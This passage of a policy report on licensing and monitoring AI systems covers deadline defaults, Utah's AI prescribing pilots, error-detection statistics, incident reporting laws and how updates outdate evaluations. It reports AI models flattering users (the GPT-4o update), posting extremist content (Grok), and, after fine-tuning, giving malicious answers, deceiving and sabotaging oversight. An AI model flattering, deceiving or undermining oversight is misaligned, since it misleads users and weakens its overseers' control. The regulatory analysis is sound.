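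Under a licence, a system normally stays off the market if the agency does not respond, whereas under the opposite rule it can be released. The table compares these rules for an agency with three review teams and a 30-day deadline. If each review takes the full 30 days, the teams can complete about 36 reviews a year.

| If the deadline passes | Five applications arrive on one day | 48 applications arrive evenly over each year |
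|---|---|---|
| The developer may release | Two systems go on sale without a review | About 12 systems a year go on sale without a review |
| Release stays unlawful | Two systems launch 30 days late | The queue grows by about four months' work each year |
| The agency gets one 30-day extension, then the developer may release | The agency reviews all five, two of them late | After about three months, roughly one system a month goes on sale without a review |

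Extending the deadline solves a sudden rush of applications, but no default rule for missed deadlines can make up for a permanent shortage of reviewers. If silence means approval, a developer can gain by answering questions slowly, so the law should pause the deadline while the agency waits for information. If silence means refusal, an official can block a product by doing nothing, which leaves the developer without a written decision to challenge. Congress could require the agency to give reasons for every delay and let the developer ask a judge to order a decision, but not an approval.

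The best default when the regulator does not respond to an application depends on what an unreviewed system could do. If the model is more capable than any already licensed, the licence should be refused, because a catastrophe would do far more harm than a late launch. If its capabilities are well within the range of existing systems, an automatic but limited release would be reasonable, perhaps to 10,000 users with the strictest filters switched on.

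### Conditions on the licence

The licensing body can also approve a system for only some purposes or people, as Utah has done in its pilots. In one pilot, the state contracted with Nolla Health, whose AI prescribes acne treatments (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The table compares conditions from the Utah pilots with possible conditions for Assistant A.

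| Type of condition | Utah's prescribing pilots | Possible condition for Assistant A |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Doctronic may renew listed drugs, but not start a new one or change a dose | It may not operate industrial equipment unsupervised |
| User groups | Nolla may not treat minors or anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding | Only verified security firms may use its hacking tools |
| Safeguards | The AI passes complex cases to a physician | Its filters must be at least as strict as in the licensed baseline |
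| Volume limits | Nolla's first stage has 100 patients | It may have at most 10,000 users in the first month |
| Logging | Doctronic records every decision point | The developer keeps flagged conversations for 90 days |
| Reporting | Nolla reports severe adverse events within 24 hours | The developer reports serious incidents within 24 hours |

Some conditions are much easier to check than others. An inspector can use account records to check whether a developer has kept to a limit of 10,000 users. A ban on a particular use is harder to enforce, because the developer first has to recognise that use in people's conversations, and some users will disguise it.

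A condition can also trigger an automatic response. In Nolla's pilot, a severe adverse event, data breach or critical failure immediately returns the system to full physician review, so nobody has to decide during an emergency whether the problem is bad enough to require it.

Other conditions cover liability. The companies in Utah's prescribing pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or be able to pay claims themselves, which reduces the risk that an injured patient wins a case and collects nothing. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford criticised Doctronic's contract as unclear about who is accountable when prescribing errors injure patients. Nolla's later agreement is clearer on one point, since it bars the company from using its terms of service to exclude liability for medical harm. Mello also warned that vendors may change a tool after approval without facing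 the same scrutiny again, which is one reason to record a licensed baseline.

### GPT-5.6 and the trusted partners

OpenAI's limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request was a staged release without a licensing law. The company first showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. On 26 June 2026 it opened the model to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July, 12 days into the restricted stage, that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

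This resembles a licence for one group of users, followed by a licence for a wider group. But without published criteria, outsiders could not tell whether the partners' experience had settled a safety question or whether officials had only needed time to finish their own tests. A written licence would have stated how long the stage should last and what evidence would end or extend it.

Trusted partners can find faults that ordinary users would also encounter, and security firms among them can repair software before attackers get the same model. But the partners' behaviour is poor evidence about misuse, because the government and the developer chose them for being trustworthy. A random group might not help much either. If one user in 100,000 would attempt a serious crime with the system, a stage with 10,000 random users would have only about a 10% chance of including such a person. The developer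 would learn more by paying skilled testers to attack the system during the stage.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has a formal scheme of temporary permissions, though for much narrower uses of AI. Its AI office, created in 2024, can relax a state rule for one company and one product if the agency that regulates the industry agrees. This works much like a licence, since it permits conduct that state rules would otherwise forbid, but the state calls it "regulatory mitigation" and says that it is neither a licence nor an endorsement. The permission is conditional and lasts for a limited time, and the state can end it at any point. Utah cannot waive federal law, and Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026) that Nolla's pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review.

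Doctronic came first. Its AI is allowed to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The company's main evidence was a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's in 99.2% of cases and its leading diagnosis agreed in 81%. This evidence was indirect, because treating a new complaint is a different task from renewing a prescription. Doctronic's chief executive also co-wrote the study.

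The state dealt with this uncertainty by dividing the pilot into stages. Under the signed agreement, physicians would check every decision for the first 250 patients before a renewal reached the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they would review every decision after it reached the pharmacy. They would then review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter that recommended suspending the pilot immediately. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good reason to continue the first stage, but it did not show when the stage should end.

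The state has since tightened that rule. At first, Doctronic could qualify for the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, an average of about 1.3 for each of the 192 drugs. Now each group of medications must reach 250 separately, and the state must still approve the move. The state also removed butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills, and flecainide, which controls heart rhythm, from the list. A presentation by the State of Utah reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another and that the disagreements generally carried mild risks. These early results are encouraging, and the state has arranged for a third party to check the data.

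Nolla's pilot goes further because the AI issues initial prescriptions instead of renewing existing ones (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The AI studies photographs of the patient's face and their answers to questions, and can choose only from approved topical treatments. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions itself and a physician reviews them afterwards. After that, physicians check a sample every week.

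The state's general description of such pilots is stricter in places. It requires two independent physicians to approve each prescription in the first stage. To advance from there, a company needs at least 95% agreement between the AI and physicians, and the AI must not miss any "hard stops" (cases it must refuse or pass to a person). If a company misses a benchmark, the pilot stays at its current stage.

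#### Length and extensions

Both agreements last 12 months, but Doctronic's term began when the parties signed in October 2025, while Nolla's began when its product became available to customers and ends on 5 October 2027. Doctronic's programme has operated only since January 2026, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026), so more than two months of its term passed before the programme started. Starting the term at launch is better if its purpose is to collect evidence from real use.

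Doctronic's agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months. The company has to ask at least 30 days before the agreement expires, and the state has to answer before that expiry date. FindLaw's *Utah Code Title 13. Commerce and Trade § 13-72-305. Program extension* records the same limit in state law as of January 2025. The state now says it may grant up to two 12-month extensions, which would allow three years in all. Neither extension is automatic, so a pilot ends if the state makes no decision.

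Utah's grounds for extending a pilot differ from those a licensing body would need. Under the January 2025 version of *Utah Admin. Code 166-72-7*, officials are to consider what the pilot has contributed to the programme, what more the state could learn, and whether new AI laws are on the way. They can consider safety only as "any other relevant factor". These criteria suit a programme meant to inform legislation, but a company could meet them with a pilot that failed, if the state learned a great deal from the failure.

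### What 100 or 500 cases can detect

Small stages usually reveal common errors but often miss rare ones. The table assumes one decision per patient, independent errors and a reviewer who notices every error.

| True rate of harmful errors | Chance of seeing at least one in 100 patients | Chance of seeing at least one in 500 patients | Expected number among the next 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
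| 5% | 99% | Almost 100% | 1,000 |
| 1% | 63% | 99% | 200 |
| 0.1% | 10% | 39% | 20 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 5% | 2 |

If the AI made a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, the first stage of Nolla's pilot would probably miss it, and so would the first two stages together. By the zero-failure rule, a perfect record with 100 patients is compatible with an error rate of up to 3%, and with 500 patients, up to 0.6%. Such error rates may be acceptable for mild acne treatments but would be much harder to accept for blood thinners, which are on Doctronic's list.

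A required agreement rate has a similar problem. Suppose the state required clinicians to agree with the system for at least 95% of 100 patients. A system with a true agreement rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time. Nolla says that clinicians agreed with its system in more than 96% of real cases, but a system with a true rate of exactly 96% would fail about 21% of the time by chance. With 500 patients, the 92% system would pass less than 1% of the time and the 96% system would fail about 11% of the time.

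The agreement rate also doesn't measure how serious the disagreements are. At 95% agreement, physicians would reject five of every 100 prescriptions, and those might be for a slightly strong cream or a drug that could harm a pregnancy. The ban on missed hard stops is meant to catch the more dangerous errors, but it works only if enough patients who should trigger a hard stop appear. If four of the first 100 patients should trigger one and the AI catches all four, its true miss rate could still be as high as 53%. The company could estimate the miss rate more precisely by testing the system on several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

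If a physician reviewing a case sees the AI's recommendation first, she may approve it because it looks reasonable. Asking her to choose a treatment before she sees the AI's would take longer but give a more independent comparison. Even then, she and the AI could make the same mistake, particularly if both rely on a photograph that hides the problem.

Checking only a sample in the final stage catches even fewer errors. If the AI handles 1,000 patients and makes one dangerous error each month, a 10% random sample has a one in ten chance of including that error. Reviewers would find such an error about once every ten months, although patients and pharmacists might report some sooner.

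A prescription can look correct when reviewed and still cause a reaction weeks later. If the pilot recruits quickly, the AI may already be prescribing on its own by then. The state could wait until the last patients in each stage have had a follow-up before opening the next stage.

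## Monitoring the system while the licence runs

Following up patients is a simple form of post-deployment monitoring, which means systematically collecting evidence about how a system behaves and what effects it has in real use. A licensing body needs this evidence even from developers who tested thoroughly, because the people who use a system rarely behave like the people who tested it.

Britain's medicines regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), tries out rules for medical AI on real products through its AI Airlock programme. The second phase covered seven products. In its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), the MHRA concludes that controlled testing does not sufficiently reproduce real-world performance, and that developers should design their monitoring before launch.

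The clearest evidence comes from TORTUS, software that turns recordings of medical consultations into clinical notes. Its developer tested two safeguards, first in a simulation and then on real consultations. One blocks instructions that would take the software outside its purpose. It worked well against simulated attempts at manipulation but had no significant effect in practice, because real clinicians rarely tried to manipulate the software. The other, called the Shell, finds and removes invented content. According to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the Shell reduced the share of text passages that strayed outside the software's purpose by 86% in the simulation (from 2.2% to 0.3%), but by only 55% in real use (from 2.9% to 1.3%).

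This evidence comes from one product, and the company ran and analysed the tests itself. For a general-purpose assistant, the mismatch could also be reversed, because some of Assistant A's users will try much harder to manipulate it than clinicians do, and perhaps harder than the developer's own testers did.

### A monitoring plan for Assistant A

A developer should submit a monitoring plan with its licence application, because if it chose the measures after launch, it could pick those that made the system look good. In *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024), González, Fuchs and colleagues similarly recommend that manufacturers of AI that reads medical scans decide before approval which measures to use, how to weigh them against each other, how to collect new test cases, and how large a change in performance counts as substantial. They also point out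 that no rule defined who should detect that a medical system had become unreliable. The developer's monitoring plan should therefore name who is responsible for detecting this.

The first step is to decide what to log. For each conversation, the developer could record the time, the language, the tools Assistant A used, whether a filter was triggered, and which version of the system was running. Assistant A changes every month, so the developer needs the version to trace a new fault to the update that caused it. The text of the conversation is more sensitive, so the developer might keep it only when something looks wrong.

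Next, the developer chooses which conversations to review. Suppose its filter flags 1% of them, or 100,000 a month. Reviewers read 1,000 of the flagged conversations and find 50 harmful answers, which suggests about 5,000 among all those flagged. They also read a random sample of 4,000 of the 9.9 million unflagged conversations and find two harmful answers, which suggests about 5,000 more. A developer that read only flagged conversations would therefore miss roughly half the harmful answers. The second estimate is very uncertain, since finding two cases is compatible with a total of anywhere from about 600 to 18,000, but the developer could not make it without the random sample.

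The 2% in the licensed baseline came from test requests, so the developer also needs a comparable measure. Each week it could send 2,000 new test requests, of the same kind as before launch, to the version people are using. It should also break the results down by group, because an overall rate of 2% could include a rate of 6% in a language that accounts for 5% of requests. The same concern arose with DeepX, a skin cancer tool in the Airlock, about patients with different skin tones.

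An AI grader can read far more answers than people can, but the Airlock's work on an NHS tool that summarises hospital records confirmed that such a grader is not enough on its own. Human checking has weaknesses too, and participants in the Airlock's workshops expected clinicians to check less carefully as they came to trust a product. Where a customer relies on staff to check Assistant A's work, the developer could track how long staff spend checking and how much they change.

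The plan then has to specify what result prompts action. If the true failure rate stays at 2%, the weekly test will find about 40 harmful answers, but chance will push the number to 53 or more once or twice a year, and to 60 or more only about once in 11 years. If the true rate rises to 3%, the test will find at least 53 in about 84% of weeks. The developer could use 53 as a warning level and 60 as an action level.

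| Finding | Who investigates | Who is told |
|---|---|---|
| 53 to 59 harmful answers in a weekly test | The developer's safety team, which repeats the test | The licensing body, in the next routine report |
| 60 or more harmful answers | Staff who do not answer to the product's managers | The licensing body, within five days |
| One answer that gives working help with a catastrophic attack | The same staff, immediately | The licensing body, within 24 hours |
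| A customer's report of a death or serious injury | The same staff, with the customer | The licensing body, within 24 hours, and any authority the law names |

Action levels should depend on how much a change matters as well as on whether it is statistically detectable, as MHRA says of all the products it studied. With 10 million conversations a month, a rise in the share of flagged conversations from 1% to 1.01% would be statistically significant but hardly worth investigating. The developer should act the same day on a single answer containing a workable plan for a biological weapon, even though one answer would not show that any rate had changed.

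### Failures that happen once in a million conversations

Suppose Assistant A fails seriously once in every million conversations, or about ten times a month. By the zero-failure rule, reviewers who recognise every failure would have to read about three million randomly chosen conversations (three divided by the failure rate) for a 95% chance of finding at least one. An automated detector that catches only half the failures would have to check about six million for the same chance.

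People cannot read three million conversations. At 200 a day, one reviewer would take about 68 years. A detector can screen every conversation, but someone has to check what it flags. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, six million conversations will produce about 6,000 false alarms along with three real failures. One reviewer could check all of these in six weeks.

Running the detector on only a sample of conversations would save computation, but screening enough of them could take longer than the licence lasts. With a 1% sample, the detector would screen 100,000 conversations a month and need five years to reach six million. By the end of a one-year licence, Assistant A would have failed seriously about 120 times, and the developer would have had only a 45% chance of finding at least one of those failures.

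A targeted search is much faster if the developer knows where to look. Suppose 90% of the failures occur in the 1% of conversations that concern hacking. The failure rate there is about one in 11,000, so careful reviewers would need to read only about 33,000 of those conversations. A random sample is also worth keeping, because the targeted search would miss the remaining 10% of failures, which might include the kind nobody had thought of.

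All of this depends on knowing what share of failures the detector catches, which the developer can estimate by planting conversations that contain known failures. If the detector catches 50 out of 100, its true detection rate is probably between 40% and 60%, and the developer needs between 5 million and 7.5 million conversations. Real failures may be harder to spot than planted ones, because the people who write the planted ones can only imitate tricks they already know.

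### Reporting duties and when they apply

Laws in the EU and the United States already set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but none of them is part of a licensing scheme for general-purpose AI. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Does it apply now? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of EU law | Formally yes, but with no practical effect yet |
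| EU Code of Practice: general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Yes, for developers that follow the code |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | No, it starts on 1 January 2027 |

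The duties in the first row, to monitor high-risk AI systems and report incidents, do not yet bind anyone, although Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* lists them as in force since 2 August 2026. High-risk systems are a legal category that includes many uses of AI in areas such as hiring and education. In 2026 the European Union postponed the rules that define this category. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover. When the European Commission proposed the delay, it explained that no system counts as high-risk until the definition applies, so the related duties have no effect before then. Its presentation is reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025). The reasoning still holds because the final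 law postpones the same definition. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish a template for the monitoring plans.

For a developer like Assistant A's, the EU duty that matters now is the separate one for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable models. It took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Models released before it took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show compliance by following the Code of Practice. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the code also requires developers to provide an update at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution.

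California's deadlines, which Mayer Brown (2025) sets out, run from the day the developer discovers the incident. Suppose that on 4 January 2027 Assistant A's developer learns that attackers have used the system to shut down a power company's network. Under the EU code, it must report by 6 January. If the incident met the American definitions, it would also have to report to New York by 7 January and to California by 19 January. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), the incidents that California covers include a catastrophic risk that results in actual harm and a loss of control that causes death or injury. Damage counts as catastrophic from $1 billion, so if the attack hurt nobody and caused $200 million in damage, the developer would probably not have to report it to California. A licensing body that wanted early warning would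 need a much lower threshold, and should ask for reports of near misses too.

Deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. A developer that looks for fewer incidents will find fewer, so it can report less without missing a deadline. The EU code reduces this problem by counting a reasonable suspicion as knowledge and by requiring developers to search for incidents, including in police reports, news coverage and social media. A licence should likewise require developers to monitor for incidents as well as report them.

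The EU's rules for high-risk systems include two provisions that would suit a licence. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* allows a developer to send an incomplete report and finish it later, so the developer has less excuse for waiting. The developer must also investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later study of the causes. For Assistant A, that would mean saving a copy of the faulty version before the next update replaced it.

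The public may learn little from these reports. According to CalMatters (2025), California's reports go to legislators and the governor, nobody can obtain them through a public records request, and companies may have trade secrets removed. The state will publish its first summary in 2027. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that it is also unclear what officials will do after receiving a report. A licensing body could at least use such reports when deciding whether to renew a licence.

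### What the developer cannot see

Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, may forbid the developer to store their conversations. TORTUS partly solved this problem from September to December 2025, when it ran the Shell on more than 130,000 consultations in which its detector had found unsupported claims. Clinicians received their usual notes while the company measured the corrections the Shell would have made. TORTUS's *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report* says the company stored no patient notes or transcripts. This method is good for counting errors but poor for investigating them, because nobody can read a conversation that later turns out to matter. Customers might accept letting the developer keep only flagged conversations, for a short time.

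Business customers also hold evidence that the developer never receives. If a hospital uses Assistant A through the API, the developer can see the advice but not what happened to the patient. Octopath, an Airlock product that looks for cancer in tissue samples, detected about 91% of cases, but its performance varied noticeably from week to week, apparently because the patients changed. A developer with no information about the patients could not tell such a change from a fault in the model. Customers may also report incidents late. Under Article 73, the 15-day reporting period can start when the customer becomes aware of an incident, so a hospital that waits ten days before telling the developer may leave it only five. A licence could require the developer's contracts to make customers report incidents to it within two days.

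Even a complete count of incidents means little without knowing how much the system was used. If Assistant A's serious incidents rise from 10 to 20 a month while its conversations rise from 5 million to 20 million, the rate has halved. A California report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces. It doesn't have to include the number of users or conversations, so the licensing body would have to ask for monthly totals separately.

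The licence should also specify the unit for reporting problems, because otherwise a developer could truthfully publish whichever figure looked better. TORTUS went outside its purpose in 2.9% of text passages, but MHRA puts the share of affected notes at about 39%. Both figures can be right. If each note had 17 passages, and each passage independently had a 2.9% chance of a problem, about 39% of notes would contain at least one.

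Many incidents will go unrecorded. Users may not notice a failure or know where to report it, and a developer may not report one for fear of losing its licence. A legal deadline alone probably won't solve this, since some clinical trial sponsors ignored their reporting duties. The licensing body can estimate how many incidents are missing by comparing two sources. Suppose the developer's monitoring finds 60 incidents in a year, users report 40 directly to the licensing body, and 12 appear in both sets. The monitoring caught 12 of the 40 that users reported, or 30%. If it caught the same share of all incidents, there were about 200, and about 112 of them appear in neither set. The true total is probably higher, because obvious incidents are more likely to appear in both.

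This comparison requires a reporting channel that does not go through the developer. California lets members of the public report incidents to the state, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, its whistleblower rules do not protect outside evaluators from retaliation. The EU code forbids developers from retaliating against evaluators who test and publish in good faith. Assessors who work inside the companies could be another source of reports.

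Some harm involves several AI systems. A criminal might ask one assistant to find a weakness in a bank's software, a second to write a program that exploits it, and a third to draft the ransom note. Each developer would see only part of the crime, and perhaps nothing suspicious. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and each developer could try to argue that its model did not. A licensing body that received reports from all three could match times, targets and pieces of code. For this to work, developers would have to report suspicious activity before they could prove that their own system had caused harm.

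Open-weight models are the hardest to monitor. If the developer of Assistant A published the model's weights, the developer would have no logs of what other people's copies did. Download counts would be a poor substitute, since one copy might serve a million people and another none. The EU code lists code repositories and social media among the places a developer can watch, and the developer might find versions there with the safeguards removed. The licensing body could test the most popular of these versions and require commercial hosts to keep the same records as other licence holders. If a criminal ran a private copy, neither the developer nor the licensing body would know about it until the harm came to light, and they might not find it even then.

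## How changes make an evaluation out of date

The evaluation report describes the version of a system that the developer tested before it got the licence. The version people are using now, which monitoring covers, can soon differ from it because the developer updates Assistant A every month and some business customers may alter their own copies. The licensing body needs to know which changes affect test results, and by how much.

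### The ChatGPT update that flattered users

OpenAI has described one harmful update in unusual detail. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training with rewards scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. Users sometimes favour answers that agree with them, so the ratings probably made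 the problem worse.

OpenAI had checked the combined version before launch. Its automated tests generally gave good results, and its safety tests focused on harm by malicious users. A small number of ChatGPT users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of the expert staff who talked to it thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI's researchers were already studying problems related to flattery, but the company had no launch test for it. The company trusted the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

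Repeating the tests from GPT-4o's original launch would probably not have prevented this. Similarly, Assistant A's developer could resend its 2,000 test requests, get 40 harmful answers again, and still release a version that encourages users to stop taking their medicine. A re-evaluation therefore needs some new tests and some people free to look for problems nobody has listed. OpenAI also expected the update to be subtle, so it did not announce it. If a licence had required the company to report only large changes, it might in good faith have left this one out.

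### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Outside researchers have measured unexplained changes in ChatGPT's models. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave each version 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June GPT-4 no longer worked through the problem before answering, even when instructed to, and it almost always answered that the number was not prime. It also answered fewer sensitive questions, which arguably made it safer.

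Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that a model gets its abilities from a long and expensive first stage of training, while later fine-tuning mostly affects which abilities it displays. They disagreed with the many people who had concluded from a study of GPT-4's March and June versions that the model had got worse. The study had at first tested whether the models could identify primes using only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the March version usually called those prime too. Both versions seemed to be guessing, with the March version usually answering that a number was prime and the June version that it was not.

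Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies less well to the later version of Chen and colleagues' study. A model that always answered "prime" would have scored 50% on that version's mix of primes and composites, well below the March model's 84%. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues included even numbers and other easy cases, which the March model could evidently recognise as composite.

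The distinction between ability and behaviour is still useful to a licensing body. If an update changes only a model's behaviour, the old capability evaluations may remain valid, but the safeguard evaluations may not, because refusing a request is a behaviour. The distinction has become less clear since 2023 because developers have used the later stages of training to teach models to reason at length, which can add abilities as well as reveal them.

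### Eight kinds of change

The GPT-4o update changed the model's weights, but many changes to AI systems do not. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) argues that evidence from an evaluation applies to the whole system, including its permissions, data and setting. Under its proposal, each test result would have an expiry date and a list of the parts it depends on, so that changing one part would cancel only the results that rely on it. The table applies this idea to Assistant A.

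| Kind of change | Example for Assistant A | Results most likely to be out of date |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The developer trains the model further for its monthly update | Potentially all of them |
| Fine-tuning for one purpose | A clinic trains its own copy on medical consultations | Safeguard results |
| System instructions | The developer tells it to be more direct | Safeguard results and tests of tone or bias |
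| Tools and memory | It can now run programs and remember past conversations | Capability results |
| Safeguards | The developer loosens a filter | Safeguard results |
| More computation at run time | It may work on a task for an hour instead of five minutes | Capability results |
| New users or uses | It becomes popular with teenagers seeking advice | Results from tests that imitated the old users |
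| The world | Attackers share a new way round its refusals | Safeguard results and the estimate of risk |

Srivastava has not tested whether this approach leads to better decisions. Its weakness is that someone has to know in advance what each result depends on. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee that adding users' ratings to its training would make GPT-4o flatter people. The licensing body could use the table to decide what to test first, but it would still need to run a few broad tests after every substantial change in case the change has unexpected effects.

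### Grok's instructions

A developer can change a system's instructions in minutes, without retraining the model. In July 2025 xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, did this several times. Fortune (2025) reported that in one set of published instructions, xAI told Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims that it could support. Late on 7 July xAI also changed the code that connects Grok to the social network X. Grok then posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off Grok's replies on X after 16 hours.

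xAI's explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes, was that the new code had accidentally added some old instructions. Its engineers experimented with the instructions and blamed three of them. These told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and be engaging. As a result, Grok repeated the extremism in the posts it was replying to. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* instead connects the episode with the published instruction to be politically incorrect. Outsiders cannot easily settle this, because xAI ran the experiments itself. But both explanations blame the instructions, and a reviewer who compared hashes of the model's weights before and after would have found no difference.

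The New York Times tested the effect of instructions more systematically. Its reporters put 41 political questions from a survey to Grok under the instructions xAI had used at different times, according to The Decoder. By 11 July, more than half the answers had moved to the right. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted by FlowingData (2025). So even a developer with a clear aim may not get a uniform result from editing the instructions. The test covered political opinions, so it doesn't measure how much instructions affect dangerous abilities.

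Instructions are also easy to change without permission. In May 2025 an xAI employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa, which Grok then repeated in public. Instructions can change quickly too. xAI revised the public instructions again on 11 July and went back to an earlier version on 15 July. A licensing body that needed 30 days to review each change would still have been reviewing the first set of instructions when xAI made both of these changes.

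### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to suit it to a particular job. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment.

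Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the result and extended it to other subjects in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They wrote 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and trained copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers to them. They asked each copy 44 unrelated questions and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts. When asked for quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers in the training data had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones, which is worrying because subtle errors are harder for a developer to find.

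The model showed mild misalignment when only a quarter of the health answers in its training data were wrong, although with computer code it took three quarters. Wang and colleagues also found a pattern of activity inside the model associated with toxic characters. This pattern became stronger when only 5% of the examples were bad, even though the 44 questions still produced no misaligned answers. In a second experiment, models trained to cheat on real programming tasks also gave no misaligned answers to the 44 questions, but other tests showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

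Later experiments have found large effects in other models, though not with every kind of data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues trained models on human-written web documents about villains and domination. The documents did not reliably cause broad misbehaviour, but artificial questions and answers based on the same material did. A company that fine-tunes an assistant on ordinary documents is therefore less likely to see this effect than the early results suggested. The damage can also be easy to undo. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the malicious answers by training the affected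 model on about 120 examples of secure code.

#### Fine-tuning with harmless data

Most companies that fine-tune a model use accurate, harmless data, but even this can make the model refuse fewer harmful requests. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model trained on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The model refused 87.0% of the harmful requests in a standard test before this training and 57.5% afterwards. Its score on medical questions hardly changed (52.5% before, 50.6% after), so a clinic that tested only its medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

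The effect of fine-tuning on safety varies widely. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), UltraMedical, a medical version of Llama-3.1-8B, gave unsafe answers to 61.2% of high-risk questions, compared with 1.6% for the original model. Another medical version reached only 4.8%. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that UltraMedical fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other medical models became less safe. The two studies used different tests, so both findings may be right. A licensing body could not rely on a model's name, its subject area or a single test to tell whether fine-tuning had made it safer.

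Repeating safety tests in only one language can also miss changes in others. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) covers models trained briefly on harmless data in several languages. After training in Portuguese, Google's Gemma-3-4B-IT complied with four times as many adversarial requests in Portuguese. But its compliance with adversarial requests in English generally fell after training in other languages. If Assistant A's developer trained it on Portuguese and repeated only the English safeguard tests, it could report an improvement even if the system had become much less safe for the Portuguese speakers the update was meant to serve.

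*Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning*, a broader analysis of 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, found that harmless fine-tuning raised some measures of safety and lowered others. These results come mostly from open-weight models, many of them small, and researchers have less evidence on how the largest commercial systems respond. But the results are enough to reject the assumption that the original model's test results still apply after fine-tuning.

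### Gains without retraining

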